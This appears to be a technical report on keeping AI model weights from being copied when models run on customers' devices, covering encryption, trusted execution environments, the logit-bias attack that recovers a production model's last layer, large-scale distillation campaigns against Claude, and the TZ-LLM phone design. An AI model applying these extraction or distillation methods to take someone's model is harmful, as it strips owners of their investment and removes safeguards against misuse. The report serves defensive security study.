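# Running AI models on customers' machines without handing over reusable weights

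## Weights, copies and trusted hardware

A company that has trained an AI model can sell the use of it in two ways. It can run the model on its own computers and send customers the answers, or it can let the model run on the customer's side, such as on a phone or a hospital server. Many customers prefer the second because their data stays with them, answers can arrive faster, and rules in healthcare and finance often limit what they may send to somebody else's server. But a model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without permission. Engineers have therefore proposed various designs that let customers get answers from a model on a machine the company doesn't control, without giving them a *reusable copy*, meaning an exact or nearly exact copy of the weights that works elsewhere.

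### What a layer does with its weights

A neural network is a long chain of layers, and most of what a layer does is multiplication. It takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights (the weight matrix) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the final outputs are good. In the copy that Counsel Stack publishes, SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, similarly defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

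Here is a tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1&2\\-1&0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is $0.5\times4+(-1)\times1+2\times2=5$. The second is $(-1)\times4+0.5\times1+1\times2=-1.5$. Many networks then apply a fixed rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero, in which case the next layer receives 5 and 0. Real models use matrices with thousands of rows, and language models include other operations, but multiplications like these are most of the computation. The order and layout of the operations is called the model's architecture, and anyone who wants to run the model needs only the architecture and the weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions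 to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

To do the sum above, the chip needs the actual 0.5. If the matrix is encrypted, the chip finds random-looking bits in place of the 0.5, and multiplying them by four gives a meaningless result. So the software decrypts the matrix first, and the plain numbers stay in memory while the chip works on them. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of inference (running a trained model to get an answer). They mention one way around this, homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on numbers without decrypting them, but in June 2025 they judged it not yet usable at the scale and speed AI needs.

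Anyone who can choose a layer's inputs and see the raw results can work out its weights. In the example layer, the input (1, 0, 0) gives 0.5 and −1, which is the first column of $W$, and the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give the other two columns. Hiding the matrix therefore doesn't protect it if the client can see the numbers going into and out of its multiplication. The weights of a whole model are much harder to recover, because fixed rules like the one about negative numbers are applied between the multiplications and an ordinary user sees only the final output.

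### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Security engineers distinguish between data *at rest* (in storage), *in transit* (crossing a network) and *in use* (while a processor works on it). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, uses these terms in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). Standard encryption protects data well at rest and in transit. In *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll describe how this protection stops in a traditional cloud when processing starts, because the software then decrypts the data.

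Encrypting the weights protects them well against a thief who steals the disk or an eavesdropper on the network, but it does very little against the owner of the machine. The software needs the key on the machine to decrypt the weights, and the owner controls the operating system, which on an ordinary computer can read the memory of every program. The owner can take the key when it arrives, or wait until the software has decrypted the weights and copy those. A stronger cipher prevents neither attack. An app maker can hide the key in deliberately tangled code, which slows an attacker down.

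*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on models that run on phones and other small devices. In one study it covers, researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. They also found that the more elaborate techniques, such as reading a model out of running memory, worked in the laboratory but frequently failed on real apps, so the argument in the last paragraph is harder to carry out than to state. But attackers may not need those techniques. A tool called DeMistify finds the model inside an app, isolates the smallest piece of the app's code that can run it, and generates scripts to drive that code, bypassing obstacles such as licence checks. It succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues conclude that the encryption and code obfuscation now in use can't stop such a tool. These were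 everyday apps, and the figures probably reflect how little effort many app makers put into protection as much as any limit on what a careful model owner could do.

A customer who receives encrypted weights can also keep them until a way to decrypt them appears, a strategy intelligence services call "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic list it among the risks of losing encrypted weights, since the key may leak or the cipher may be broken. The worry became more concrete in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports, however, that American authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. In most settings an attacker would first have to steal the encrypted file, but a design that ships encrypted weights to customers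 gives every customer the file from the first day.

### Who hides what from whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties to an inference. The *model owner* holds the rights to the weights and wants to keep them, and usually the architecture too, secret from the other two. The *client* supplies the questions, gets the answers, and wants to keep both secret from the other two. The *operator* runs the machine and wants to be able to assure the others that it can't see their secrets, though it has none of its own to protect here.

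When a model runs on a phone or on a bank's own servers, the client is also the operator. The client no longer needs to hide its queries from a separate operator, but the model owner's weights are much harder to protect, because the client has administrator rights and physical access to the hardware. The client also has to host a program that handles its private data and that it can't inspect at runtime, so it will want some assurance about what the program does.

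Owners protect their weights to preserve their investment and to prevent misuse. Bartock and colleagues describe a model as intellectual property and a competitive advantage. ProtoThema, citing the Financial Times, reports that stealing one of the largest models would spare a thief billions of dollars in training costs. A company that keeps its weights can also watch for dangerous requests, refuse them and close accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people hold the weights, because they can bypass them (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The Californian law treats theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or bodily injury.

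These two reasons set different standards. If the worry is commercial, a design succeeds when stealing the model costs more than licensing it. If the model could help someone build a weapon, even one theft by anybody may be too many, and price is a weak deterrent to a government. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-level scale for the security of weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two levels are for models with dangerous abilities and have to hold against state-sponsored hackers. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below level three, according to ProtoThema. Reuters could not confirm this, according to its story in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The reported rating covers weights that the companies guard inside their own organisations, and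 a copy in a customer's building would lack most of those protections.

### Memory the machine's owner cannot read

If the unencrypted weights have to be in memory, one option is to keep them in memory that the machine's owner can't read. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a processor that prevents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading or changing its memory and code. Everything else is the untrusted side, which papers about phones call the "rich execution environment", or REE. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) explains how server processors do this. The TEE shares the ordinary memory chips with other software, but the processor encrypts whatever the TEE writes there and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that no software can access. An administrator who dumps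 the memory holding a model's weights therefore gets encrypted bytes.

Large models do their heavy arithmetic on an accelerator, such as a graphics chip (GPU) or a phone's neural processor, which is usually outside the main processor's TEE. Unless the accelerator has its own protection or the TEE can take sole control of it, the weights are exposed when they are sent to it. Nvidia's server GPUs support confidential computing from the Hopper generation onward (Confidential Computing Consortium, *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing*, 2026). Where the accelerator lacks such support, a designer has to run the model slowly inside the TEE, find a way to bring the accelerator into the TEE, or send the accelerator something other than the real weights.

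A TEE is of little use to a remote model owner who can't verify that it is there. *Attestation* is a statement, signed by a key inside the hardware, that identifies the hardware and the code running on it. For example, a model owner can send a random number to a customer's server and get back a report that contains the number, a fingerprint of the loaded program and the chip's signature. If the owner doesn't recognize the fingerprint, they can withhold the decryption key. The random number shows that the report is fresh. The owner checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, so the owner has to trust the manufacturer.

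The Confidential Computing Consortium warns that attestation will not reveal a break-in after launch, because the fingerprint mostly covers the program as it was when it started. Some TEEs don't offer remote attestation, which is why ANSSI leaves TrustZone, the TEE built into Arm processors and common in phones, out of its analysis. The Consortium defines *confidential computing* as using attested TEEs to protect data in use, so a server that has the hardware switched on but skips attestation doesn't qualify.

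Any claim that a TEE is secure depends on a *threat model*, which lists the attacks the design is meant to resist and those it leaves out. The Confidential Computing Consortium's 2022 threat model includes a hostile operating system and a device that taps the lines to memory, but excludes an attacker who scrapes the chip open and probes it with an electron microscope. Sources disagree about which physical attacks are covered. The Consortium counted "basic" physical attacks as in scope in 2022, but in its 2026 paper it says only that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and relies partly on the data centre's own locks and guards. ANSSI says that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise.

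ANSSI sorts attackers into four kinds: another tenant on the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. A customer who owns the machine can be both a malicious administrator and someone with physical access. ANSSI advises anyone who considers the operator potentially hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and to move to a provider they trust or to their own hardware. That advice is sensible for a hospital choosing a cloud, but a model owner who has agreed to run on the customer's hardware has already given up both alternatives. The Consortium's stated aim is to make attacks uneconomic, which depends on the value of what is being protected. An attack too expensive to justify for one company's payroll records might be worthwhile for a model that cost billions to train.

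Even when nobody can look inside a TEE, an observer may be able to infer its secrets from a *side channel*, such as the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a chip that processes a secret key bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1, so that someone measuring its power use can work out the key. Adding a dummy second operation after every 0 makes the two look alike. Side channels can also reveal information about models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that timed a device's shared cache memory to learn a model's architecture and input image size, which made later extraction up to 5.8 times as effective as a blind attempt. Another attack used timings on a phone's GPU to identify architectures with 97.2% accuracy, even after the defenders had disguised the names of the operations. Neither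 attack read out the weights themselves. According to ANSSI, chip vendors do not consider several known side channels closed.

### Four ways to withhold a copy

There are four basic ways to deny a client a reusable copy, and designers sometimes combine them. The owner can keep the weights and send only answers, though a client can then train an imitation on those answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale. The owner can also send encrypted weights that are decrypted only inside protected hardware, a trusted execution environment (TEE). This protection depends on the chip's maker and on how well the TEE resists whoever has the machine. A third option is to release a disguised or incomplete model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues review defences that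 shuffle the weights in a secret pattern, and others that keep a few critical layers in a TEE and leave the rest on the untrusted side. The client may then hold most of the numbers, so the owner relies on nobody being able to work out the rest. Finally, the client's machine can compute under encryption without ever seeing the plain weights. This removes the need to trust the hardware with them but is much slower. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates homomorphic encryption "low" for speed of computation and a typical TEE "high-medium".

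## Hosted models: the weights never leave the provider

The simplest way to keep the weights from a customer is to offer the model as a hosted service, running it on the owner's own or rented computers. The customer's software sends each request over the internet through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format for requests and replies) and gets back an answer. The customer never receives the weights, even in encrypted form. The owner has to trust its own servers and staff, and its cloud provider if it rents the machines, but it doesn't have to trust the customer's hardware.

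With a hosted model, the client loses access whenever the network connection fails. The client's data also leaves the premises, and the client can't see where it goes next. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed their own customers' live conversations to Claude and used the replies as training data. If the allegation is right, data that customers had agreed to share with one company also reached Anthropic. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). They also included working login credentials for a body linked to Russia's defence ministry, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

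### What the scores reveal about the last layer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Some APIs used to return a few of these scores with the text, which helps developers judge how sure the model was. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an attacker can use the scores to recover some of the model's weights.

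The scores come from one last multiplication:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the list of $h$ numbers that the rest of the model produces from it, and $W$ is a weight matrix with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary. The number $h$, called the model's width, is much smaller than $l$. In Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, $h$ is 4,096 and $l$ is 32,000. So 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores, and the scores can't vary freely.

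A toy model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three tokens shows what an observer can do with that:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The third score is always the sum of the first two. Suppose three prompts give the score lists (4, 1, 5), (2, 3, 5) and (0, 6, 6). The last list is a weighted sum of the other two: −1.2 times the first plus 2.4 times the second. Every further list will be too, so an observer who has never seen $W$ can conclude that the width is two. For a real model, the observer collects more lists than the largest plausible width and counts how many are independent of one another. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width.

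The same lists nearly give away $W$ itself. Standard linear algebra turns them into a matrix $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown table of $h$ by $h$ numbers. The scores can't settle what $G$ is, because

$$(WG)\,(G^{-1}g(p)) = W\,g(p)$$

Recovering a layer "up to a linear transformation" means recovering an altered version of its matrix that would give exactly the same scores if the layers before it applied the inverse transformation to their output.

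Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned the whole list of scores. OpenAI's returned the top five, as log-probabilities. But it also let developers steer the output by adding a bonus to any token's score, and a large enough bonus lifts any token into the visible five. This made the short list of scores harmful, although the providers had assumed it was safe.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five of its models. For the two oldest, ada and babbage, finding the width cost $1 and $2, and extracting the last layer cost $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the width, which cost $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the last layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish the ones for GPT-3.5.

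OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues list several possible fixes, including removing the bonus, adding noise to the scores, and refusing requests that both use the bonus and ask for scores. The last fix makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it. Even without scores, an attacker can raise a token's bonus until the model picks that token, then infer the score from the size of the bonus. In the researchers' tests, the best method of this kind took about 15 times as many queries per score.

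The stolen layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, it would be 131 million weights, or under 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it, because that layer's results pass through non-linear steps, like the rule about negative numbers in the last section, before they affect the scores. Earlier attacks had recovered whole networks from their answers, but only small, simple ones.

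### Training an imitation

An attacker who wants a useful model may not need the weights. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The attacker sends the teacher many prompts, stores the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until it tends to give similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) points out that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An attacker who does this without the owner's permission gets an imitation of the model, called a surrogate model.

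Distillation works better with scores, because they also show which other tokens the teacher could have produced and how likely each one was. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models don't expose these scores, so an outsider has to train on text alone. The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so companies usually hide it and show a summary.

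A surrogate is not a reusable copy in this report's sense. Its weights are different numbers, often in a different architecture, and it learns only what the attacker's prompts bring out. Someone who steals the original file gets all of the model's abilities at once, including those nobody has tested. The distiller also needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it. Carlini and colleagues distinguish *fidelity*, where the stolen model matches the original on all inputs, from *accuracy*, where it performs as well on some kind of task. Distillation aims at accuracy, which may be all that a competitor wants. It may also be enough for someone who wants a dangerous ability without the safeguards, since the distiller need not train the surrogate to refuse.

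In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic later wrote to two US senators about a campaign by Alibaba, which it put at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave larger figures in September, which the table lists as reported by unwire.hk.

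| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so the increase from 28.8 million to 151 million may reflect better detection as much as growth. According to unwire.hk, the Alibaba operators attached to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and used the results to train three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model.

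The US government supports this general account. The accusations against six firms mentioned in the last section come from NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory says the firms have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024 and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies have also been accused of training on other people's data without permission.

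### How close the imitations come

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good the resulting model is. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls it a crude measure and points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse. In an experiment in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026), the teacher was a closed model behind an API, and its responses averaged only 247 tokens. Students trained directly on these responses wrote shorter and shorter answers, and in the case the paper follows in detail, the student's test score fell almost to zero. A gentler method, which used the same material to guide the student's own attempts, kept performance stable or improved it slightly.

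Imitation worked better in other experiments. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the summaries that commercial frontier models show in place of their full reasoning. Even students that treated every example alike gained some real ability, and the researchers warn against assuming that showing only summaries removes the risk of distillation.

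How closely a student matches its teacher also depends on what you measure. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) tested a student with under a billion weights on writing summaries. Training closed 92% of the gap between the untrained student and its teacher in summary length, but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source text.

A student of that size is tiny compared with the models a rival company would train, and the evidence at full scale is indirect. Anthropic says Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop its GLM-5.3. A US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The rating doesn't show how much of that capability came from Claude and how much from Zhipu's own work.

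### What the provider can do about it

A provider can hide the scores with little loss to most users, or replace the reasoning with a summary, which takes away somewhat more. But summaries may protect less than they appear to. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have tested such defences against an unrealistic attacker, who distils and then stops. A serious attacker would go on to reinforcement learning, in which the student model practises on problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The paper compares students trained on the full hidden reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini with students trained on rough reconstructions of it from the public summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two groups performed about equally well. The students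 had at most 3 billion weights and the tests covered only maths, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop others from using its answers to train a copy. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used GPT-5.6-Luna, which shows no reasoning, as the teacher. A separate model invented plausible reasoning for each visible answer, and student models trained on both scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, than those trained on the answers alone. A provider could also shorten the answers, but Javaheri and colleagues point out that a proof with missing steps is as useless to an honest mathematician as it is to someone copying the model.

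Providers could also make their answers less useful as training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes how to adjust the teacher's choice of tokens so that its reasoning still reads as likely text but harms a student that learns from it. The three US agencies similarly recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. Javaheri and colleagues tried antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The student did worse at first, but reinforcement learning closed nearly all of the gap at the two lower strengths. Most providers would probably reject even the 10% loss if it affected every customer. Allouah and colleagues found that when the student gave more weight to the most instructive answers, its accuracy against the leading defences was roughly 50% higher than in the usual tests.

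The remaining defence is to monitor customers. Providers limit how fast an account can send requests, check who is behind it, and look for patterns typical of distillation. Per-account limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. The February campaigns averaged under 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a keen programmer. The agencies also describe a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. To catch such a network, the provider has to link queries across accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider this the most promising direction, though they believe existing systems mostly recognise a campaign in hindsight.

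Anthropic has since reported quicker results. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. The company restricted how reasoning can move between accounts, trained classifiers to block attempts at extracting it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also bans some networks within two hours and now charges for certain blocked requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The company says it has turned away significant revenue.

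This reduction is large, but it covers only reasoning tokens taken through Anthropic's own platform. KultureGeek notes that distillers may have moved to other providers. They can also still collect ordinary answers, which the experiments above suggest are worth having. Some distillers never contact the provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers of legitimate users' conversation logs, and unwire.hk names the Chinese company SenseTime as one that obtained Claude conversations this way. Account checks can't catch this because the accounts belong to real customers.

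### Black-box access as the yardstick

The client of a hosted model has *black-box access*, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. A client who runs a protected model on their own phone or server has at least that much access. They can ignore the encrypted file and the TEE, query the model and train a student model on its answers. So no design that shows the client answers can protect a model better than black-box access does. This is true even of encrypted computation between client and server, because the client still reads the answer at the end.

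*Black-box access* can therefore serve as a baseline for the other designs. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) uses it to judge designs that keep part of a model in a TEE and expose the rest. Its upper limit for security is a TEE that holds the whole model and returns only a label, such as "cat". A tester can build one surrogate from the labels alone and another from the labels plus everything the design exposes. If the second surrogate is clearly better, the exposed part is leaking useful information about the model. The comparison is fair only if both attackers see the same kind of output and can make the same number of queries. A language model returns whole paragraphs, so even if its weights stay completely secret, it is easier to imitate than a model that returns only labels.

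The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. *No Privacy Left Outside* assumes an attacker whose queries amount to less than 1% of the model's training data. A hosted provider can try to enforce such a limit because every query passes through its servers. When a model runs offline on the client's machine, no provider can count the queries or close the account, so the only limits are the machine's speed and any counter the designer builds into the TEE.

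## TZ-LLM: encrypted weights loaded piece by piece on a phone

A model that works offline must have its weights on the phone. TZ-LLM, a research system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, keeps the weights encrypted in the phone's storage and decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, describe it as the first attempt to use Arm's TrustZone to keep on-device language models secret. The idea is simple, and most of their work went into making the system fast enough to use.

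### Encrypted in storage, plain in memory

Many app makers have shipped their models unencrypted. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption, so anyone who unpacked the app had a reusable copy. On Google Play, 26% of these machine-learning apps encrypted their models, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant.

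Encryption often didn't protect the others. Sun and colleagues ran apps on their own phones and used a deliberately simple tool to search the memory for models that the apps had already decrypted. They tried 82 apps, got the machine-learning feature to work in 29, and recovered models from 18 of those (62%, though the paper prints 66%). Many apps license the same models from the same suppliers, so the successful attacks exposed 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each of its models and then encrypted the package containing them, but the unencrypted models still appeared in memory.

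*SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on encrypted models, reports that attackers count on finding unencrypted weights in memory, no matter how many times an app has encrypted the file. The attack doesn't always work the first time. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a pilot study on encrypted models from real apps, in which some attempts failed because an app used a decryption routine the researchers hadn't identified. Others produced a model without the information needed to prepare its inputs. Such obstacles slow an attacker down, but the effort may be worthwhile, since Sun and colleagues cite a price of $50,000 to $200,000 a year for one supplier's offline licence.

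The figures from Sun and colleagues are several years old, and later studies have measured other things. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that developers had obfuscated only 10.63% of the models in the iPhone apps it examined. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) covers the models that Apple builds into its devices for jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery charging. The researchers could read the weights in 368 of 1,137 files. The files include many copies of the same model for different devices, and those they couldn't read weren't necessarily encrypted, since the automatic scan couldn't interpret every format. Apple may also see little commercial value in a battery predictor. For ordinary apps, the best recent evidence is the DeMistify result described earlier, reported by Tsiatsikas and colleagues,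 which suggests that the problem persists.

Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked. Five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware that could keep models encrypted securely. Phones already had a TEE at the time, but the researchers thought it impractical to run whole models there. More than half of the apps in their study used the phone's graphics chip for speed, which a program in the TEE couldn't easily do.

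### How TrustZone divides a phone

TrustZone gives one processor two states, secure and non-secure. Android and its apps run in the untrusted, non-secure state. A second, much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs run in the secure state and handle jobs such as guarding keys. Software switches states with a special instruction that calls the secure monitor, the most privileged program on the chip.

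The two sides share the same memory chips. A hardware filter checks each access to memory and blocks the untrusted side from any region marked as secure. A similar filter controls access to devices, so the designer can reserve a device such as a fingerprint reader for the secure side. The filters apply to Android's kernel as well as to apps, so a user who has taken full control of Android by jailbreaking the phone still can't use Android to read secure memory.

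This works well for keys, which are tiny, but it has two drawbacks for language models. First, the memory filter can protect only eight regions, and each has to be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Manufacturers therefore set a small region aside when the phone starts. It is typically 10 to 32 megabytes, according to *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a design that uses virtual machines instead of TrustZone's secure side. Second, manufacturers normally assign the phone's accelerator, the neural processing unit (NPU), to the untrusted side, so a program in the TEE can use only the main processor.

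### Llama-3-8B the slow way

Wang and colleagues use Llama-3-8B, an openly available model from Meta with 8 billion weights, to show the effect of these drawbacks. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, it takes up about 8 gigabytes. Few phones have enough memory to reserve that much permanently as secure memory. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built *FlexServe*, another system from the same university, found that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB right after starting up. When they reserved 8 GB for the TEE on a test board with the same amount of memory, the throughput of a database running on the untrusted side fell from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second.

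The alternative is to claim the memory when a question arrives and give it back afterwards. The TEE then has to prepare the whole model from scratch each time:

| Step | Time for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|
| Start the software that runs the model | 2.3 s |
| Clear an unbroken 8 GB stretch of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the encrypted weights from flash storage at 2 GB/s | about 4 s |
| Decrypt them | 0.9 s |

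The paper's total is 11.6 seconds. Protection accounts for roughly 5 of those seconds, since an unprotected app that loaded its model for each question would also have to start its software and read the file. Most of the 5 seconds is spent clearing memory. Android scatters its data across memory in small pages, and its kernel, Linux, has to move those pages before it can free one long, unbroken stretch. Decryption takes less than a second.

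This preparation takes far less time than the computation does on the main processor. Before a language model can write anything, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. For a prompt of 512 tokens, perhaps a page of text, the main processor needed 164 seconds. Wang and colleagues measured the NPU as 12.5 times as fast at this stage, which would cut the time to about 13 seconds. A usable design therefore needs the NPU. The 11.6 seconds of preparation are then nearly as long as the computation, so it becomes worthwhile to run the two at the same time.

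### Loading the weights in the order of the layers

TZ-LLM stores the model as an encrypted file in ordinary flash storage. The key that decrypts the file is also in flash, encrypted with a second key that the hardware reserves for the TEE. Only the TEE's operating system can decrypt the model key, and it gives access to that key only to the program that runs the language model. Someone who copies everything in storage gets the model and its key only in encrypted form.

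The untrusted side still does most of the fetching and carrying, because it runs the file system and manages the memory. For each batch of weights, the system goes through these steps:

1. Linux clears a block of memory directly next to the secure region. The TEE checks that the block really is adjacent, since a hostile kernel could return any address it liked.
2. The untrusted file system reads the next encrypted weights from flash straight into the block, which isn't yet protected.
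3. The TEE extends the secure region over the block, which shuts out the untrusted side.
4. The TEE decrypts the weights and compares them with a checksum, in case the untrusted side supplied a forged file.

The order of the last two steps keeps the weights secret. The filter cuts off the untrusted side's access to the block before the weights are decrypted, so that side can read only encrypted bytes. Loading the data directly into its final location also saves the memory a second copy would need.

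TZ-LLM starts computing before all 8 GB have loaded. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the program can predict which weights it will need next. While the NPU works on one layer, the TEE can decrypt the weights for the next, and the flash storage can deliver the weights for the layer after that.

Suppose the 8 GB of weights are spread evenly over 32 layers. For each layer, reading the weights from flash takes about 0.13 seconds, clearing memory for them takes another 0.13 seconds, and decrypting them takes 0.03 seconds. With a 512-token prompt, the NPU needs about 13 seconds in total, or 0.4 seconds per layer, so the next layer's weights can be ready before the current layer is finished. With a 32-token prompt, the NPU needs only about 0.03 seconds per layer and spends most of its time waiting for weights. The first token can't arrive until the whole model has been read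 from flash, which takes at least 4 seconds.

The overlap is imperfect in practice because the main processor has to clear memory, decrypt weights and also do the parts of each layer that the NPU can't. TZ-LLM gives priority to any computation that is ready to run. If there is none, the processor prepares the weights that the model will need soonest. TZ-LLM also splits this preparation into small pieces so that the processor can interrupt it when a computation becomes ready. Overlapping the work cut the wait by up to 31.7% compared with a version that did the steps in sequence, and the interruptions cut it by up to a further 16.2%.

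After the model finishes an answer, TZ-LLM keeps as many weights in secure memory as the phone can spare. If Android needs memory back, the TEE wipes and releases the last layers first, so the next question can start on the first layers immediately while the rest load. Releasing from the end also keeps the secure region in one piece, as TrustZone requires. Keeping more of the model in memory steadily shortens the wait, up to the point where the remaining layers can load during computation without adding delay.

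TZ-LLM loads the weights piece by piece only during prefill. During decoding, when the model writes its answer, it goes through all the layers again for each token, so TZ-LLM keeps the entire model in secure memory throughout. Reading 8 GB from flash each time would add about 4 seconds per token.

### Sharing the accelerator

The TEE could take over the NPU by loading its own copy of the NPU's driver, the software that operates the chip. For the chip that Wang and colleagues used, this would add more than 60,000 lines of code to the TEE, because the driver depends on large parts of Linux. An attacker might find a flaw in any of those lines. Handing the NPU from one full driver to another also takes 32 milliseconds each time.

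TZ-LLM leaves that driver on the untrusted side, where it still manages the power supply and job queue. A second driver of about 1,000 lines runs in the TEE and can do little more than start a job and detect when it finishes. For each protected job, this small driver puts an empty placeholder in the ordinary queue. When the placeholder reaches the front, the untrusted driver hands the NPU to the small driver, then takes it back once the job is done. Other apps can use the NPU between protected jobs.

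To hand over the NPU, the TEE first cuts off the untrusted side's access to the NPU's controls, then waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU into secure memory. If it opened the memory first, a job that an attacker had already started could use the NPU to copy the weights out. The small driver numbers the protected jobs and checks the numbers so that a hostile Linux can't repeat jobs or run them in the wrong order. The untrusted side can still refuse to run a job, which stops the model from working but reveals nothing.

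### What the protection costs

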